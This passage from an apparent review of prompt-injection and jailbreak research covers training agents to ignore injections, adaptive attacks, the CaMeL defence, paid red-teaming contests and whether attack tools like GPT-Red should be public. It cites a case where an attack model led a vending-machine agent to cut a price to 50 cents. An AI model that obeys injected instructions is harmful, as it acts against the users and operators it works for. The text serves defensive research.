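A positive score means that the token is consistent with ignoring the injection, so training makes that token more likely. They also train the agent to check that each planned action serves the user's request. With both changes and the more varied attacks, Qwen completed 64.9% of harmless tasks and Llama 41.2%. Out of 97 tasks, Qwen completed only three more than its untrained version and Llama only one more, so the result is best read as no measurable loss in performance on harmless tasks.

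After the new training, adaptive attacks succeeded at most 10% of the time against the three models tested this way. Without that training, GPT-OSS-20B, one of the three, failed 92.5% of the time. But the attacking model was small, and its instructions weren't tailored to this defence. Other trained defences looked just as strong until someone tailored an attack to them.

### Limiting what the system may do

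A designer can use a new attack to find a permission that is too broad. GPT-Red got an office vending-machine agent to cut a price to 50 cents. A developer could train the agent to resist messages like GPT-Red's, or could require a person to approve any large price cut. Requiring approval would stop every version of the attack, including ones nobody has thought of, but genuine large discounts would also have to wait for approval.

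CaMeL, which sets an agent's plan in advance, applies this principle more widely. In tests by He and colleagues on Qwen, fixed attacks succeeded 1.7% of the time with CaMeL and 33.3% without it. The share of harmless tasks the agent completed fell modestly, from 61.9% without CaMeL to 57.7% with it. The agent did far better than in the earlier test of CaMeL, so the size of the loss depends heavily on the tasks and the model. Such limits do little against jailbreaks, where the answer itself is harmful.

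### Paying people for different attacks

Human attackers are a useful source of variety if automated attackers tend to repeat themselves. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) describes a contest that began in October 2026. Participants hid instructions in material that AI agents would read, and competed for $300,000 from Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI.

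Fewer people can now do this work. Matt Fredrikson, Gray Swan's chief executive, told Kahn that attacking agents takes much more technical skill than fooling a chatbot did. The best performer on the company's original platform, launched in 2024, was a lawyer from Melbourne. The new platform includes beginners' challenges and training certificates, partly to attract new people.

People also repeat attacks. In the competition described in the section on transfer, one participant wrote 63 nearly identical successful attacks. A contest that pays for every success encourages this repetition. Anthropic instead offers up to $35,000 for each novel universal jailbreak of its classifiers.

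### Should attack tools be public?

OpenAI keeps GPT-Red for internal use. The main argument for this is that releasing a trained attacker would let people with little skill attack products whose developers haven't been able to train against it. Sharma and colleagues likewise left some details of their classifiers out of their paper to protect the system. The drawback of keeping GPT-Red internal is that outsiders can't run it on their own agents or use it to check OpenAI's results.

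Panfilov and colleagues want automated attack research to become a minimum test for new defences, and they released the code for *Claudini*, which makes that test easier for other teams to apply. Peng and colleagues also published their attacks and defences, hoping that others would improve on them. Nasr and colleagues did not release the code for their search, so other teams have to rebuild it, which makes results harder to compare.

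Fang and colleagues warn that their system, *Jailbreak Foundry*, helps defenders rerun published attacks on each new model but could also help an attacker turn a paper into a working program. Their results suggest that withholding code gives limited protection once a method is public, since the system rebuilt attacks quickly and copies made from the paper alone still often worked.

Withholding a trained attacker protects more than withholding an attack algorithm, because recreating GPT-Red would take an enormous training run. Claudini's algorithms are easy to copy but need the target's weights, so releasing them mainly endangers open models, whose developers can't patch copies that people have already downloaded.

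Gray Swan already runs private contests in which vetted participants sign confidentiality agreements. OpenAI could let outside testers use GPT-Red on similar terms, as a middle option between full release and full secrecy.
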